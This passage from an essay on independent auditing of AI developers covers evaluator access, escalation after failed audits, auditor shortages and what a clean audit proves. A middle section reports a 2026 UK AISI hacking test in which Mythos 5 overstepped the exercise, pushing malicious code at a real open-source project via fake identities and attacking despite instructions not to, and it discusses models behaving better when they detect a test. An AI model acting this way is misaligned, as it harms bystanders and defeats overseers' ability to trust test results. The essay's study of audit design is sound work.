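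Both sides could be partly right. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share information that the company's rules forbid sharing. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened here without knowing which information and which rule were involved.

The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. The researchers wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers aren't neutral, but the fear is plausible, because employees who don't know what is allowed have good reason to tell an evaluator less. Even a justified dismissal could have this effect if the company doesn't explain what the person did wrong.

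SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover what employees tell an outside evaluator such as METR. A written agreement could fill this gap by stating in advance what staff may tell the evaluator. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for eight weeks and allows staff to share confidential information. A company that agrees to this gives up some control over its secrets and may find it harder to punish a real leak. But without such an agreement, the evaluator can't tell whether staff have nothing to add or are withholding something.

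### What should follow a bad result

METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal by the company to fix a weakness. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, which is encouraging, but repairing its own monitoring was also in its interest. A finding that required it to delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors first report to a named senior employee who is responsible for the response. If that failed, they would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the most serious unresolved cases would eventually go to a government agency. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. Homewood and colleagues add the option of holding back certain releases until the company complies again.

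The penalty for failing an audit should depend on how accurate the audit is, because a wrong result can delay a safe model. Suppose a developer has ten safe releases a year and each failed audit delays a release by four weeks. If the audit wrongly fails 5% of these releases, the developer loses an average of two weeks a year across all of them. If it wrongly fails 30%, the loss is 12 weeks. Losing two weeks seems tolerable if the audits catch dangerous models, but losing 12 would give companies a fair reason to resist.

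### The British test of Mythos 5

UK AISI's July 2026 test is the best evidence on that question, because it exposed a serious problem in a model and serious problems in the testing. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how it set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, 122 times in all. The institute gave the models internet access and had the developers' hacking safeguards switched off to see their full abilities.

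In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise, taking 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

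| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would complete nine runs without misbehaving 39% of the time.

Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic's release review had rated the risk of the model acting against human interests as very low. The outside test brought out behaviour that readers of that published rating would have had little reason to expect. The test conditions were unusual, so this doesn't prove that the review was careless.

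The institute also made mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear solvable only by going outside the exercise. Nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute had no system for watching this test as it ran, so general security monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour. UK AISI published all this itself and arranged for METR to review it independently. The independent review was sensible because a tester investigating its own accident has the same conflict of interest as a developer reviewing its own model.

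Outside experts interpreted the episode differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought talk of AI "going rogue" could hide the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried because similar behaviour had appeared at several companies that all had strong financial reasons to prevent it.

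Later experiments partly answer Mitchell's objection. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation at UK AISI in a simulation without internet access. They gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked it directly, the model increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm someone, but its rate of attack did not fall. It still attacked in 3 of 25 trials after they added an explicit instruction not to. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

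The gap between a model's answers and its behavior matters for any audit that relies on questioning the model. An auditor who only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable could easily have been reassured.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October as the institute's findings. It confirms the count of nine runs out of 43 and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two organisations shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Even so, Anthropic accepted an embarrassing outside result about its own product.

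XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement over whether newer Claude models attacked less because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness explains part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

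This is the most serious form of the complaint that the tests are immature. If a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave at work, and more capable models may be better at detecting tests. This is also a reason to let assessors see what models do in ordinary use inside the company, where there is no test to detect.

### Too few auditors, and what a pass is worth

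Few people can do this work. Six companies with five permanent assessors each would need 30, and more if the assessors rotate. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations will have to move staff from research and pre-release testing. Demand is about to rise anyway because of the December deadline for hiring auditors and Illinois's audit requirement from 2028. Accreditation and shared contracts would help new organisations enter the field, and several organisations could combine their specialists on one audit. If the field grows too fast, though, companies will be able to find auditors who can do little more than fill in a checklist.

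A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 50% chance of having one dangerous flaw, equally likely to be in any of its ten systems. An auditor examines three systems and has an 80% chance of noticing the flaw if it is in one of them. The chance that the flaw exists and the auditor doesn't find it is then 0.50 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38, and the chance of a clean report is 0.50 + 0.38 = 0.88. After a clean report, the chance that the company has the flaw is still 0.38 / 0.88, or about 43%, down from 50%.

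If the auditor examined all ten systems equally well, a clean report would cut the chance to about 17%. A headline saying the company had "passed an independent audit" would be accurate in both cases, so a customer or legislator can tell them apart only if the auditor states how many systems it examined, how closely, and when.
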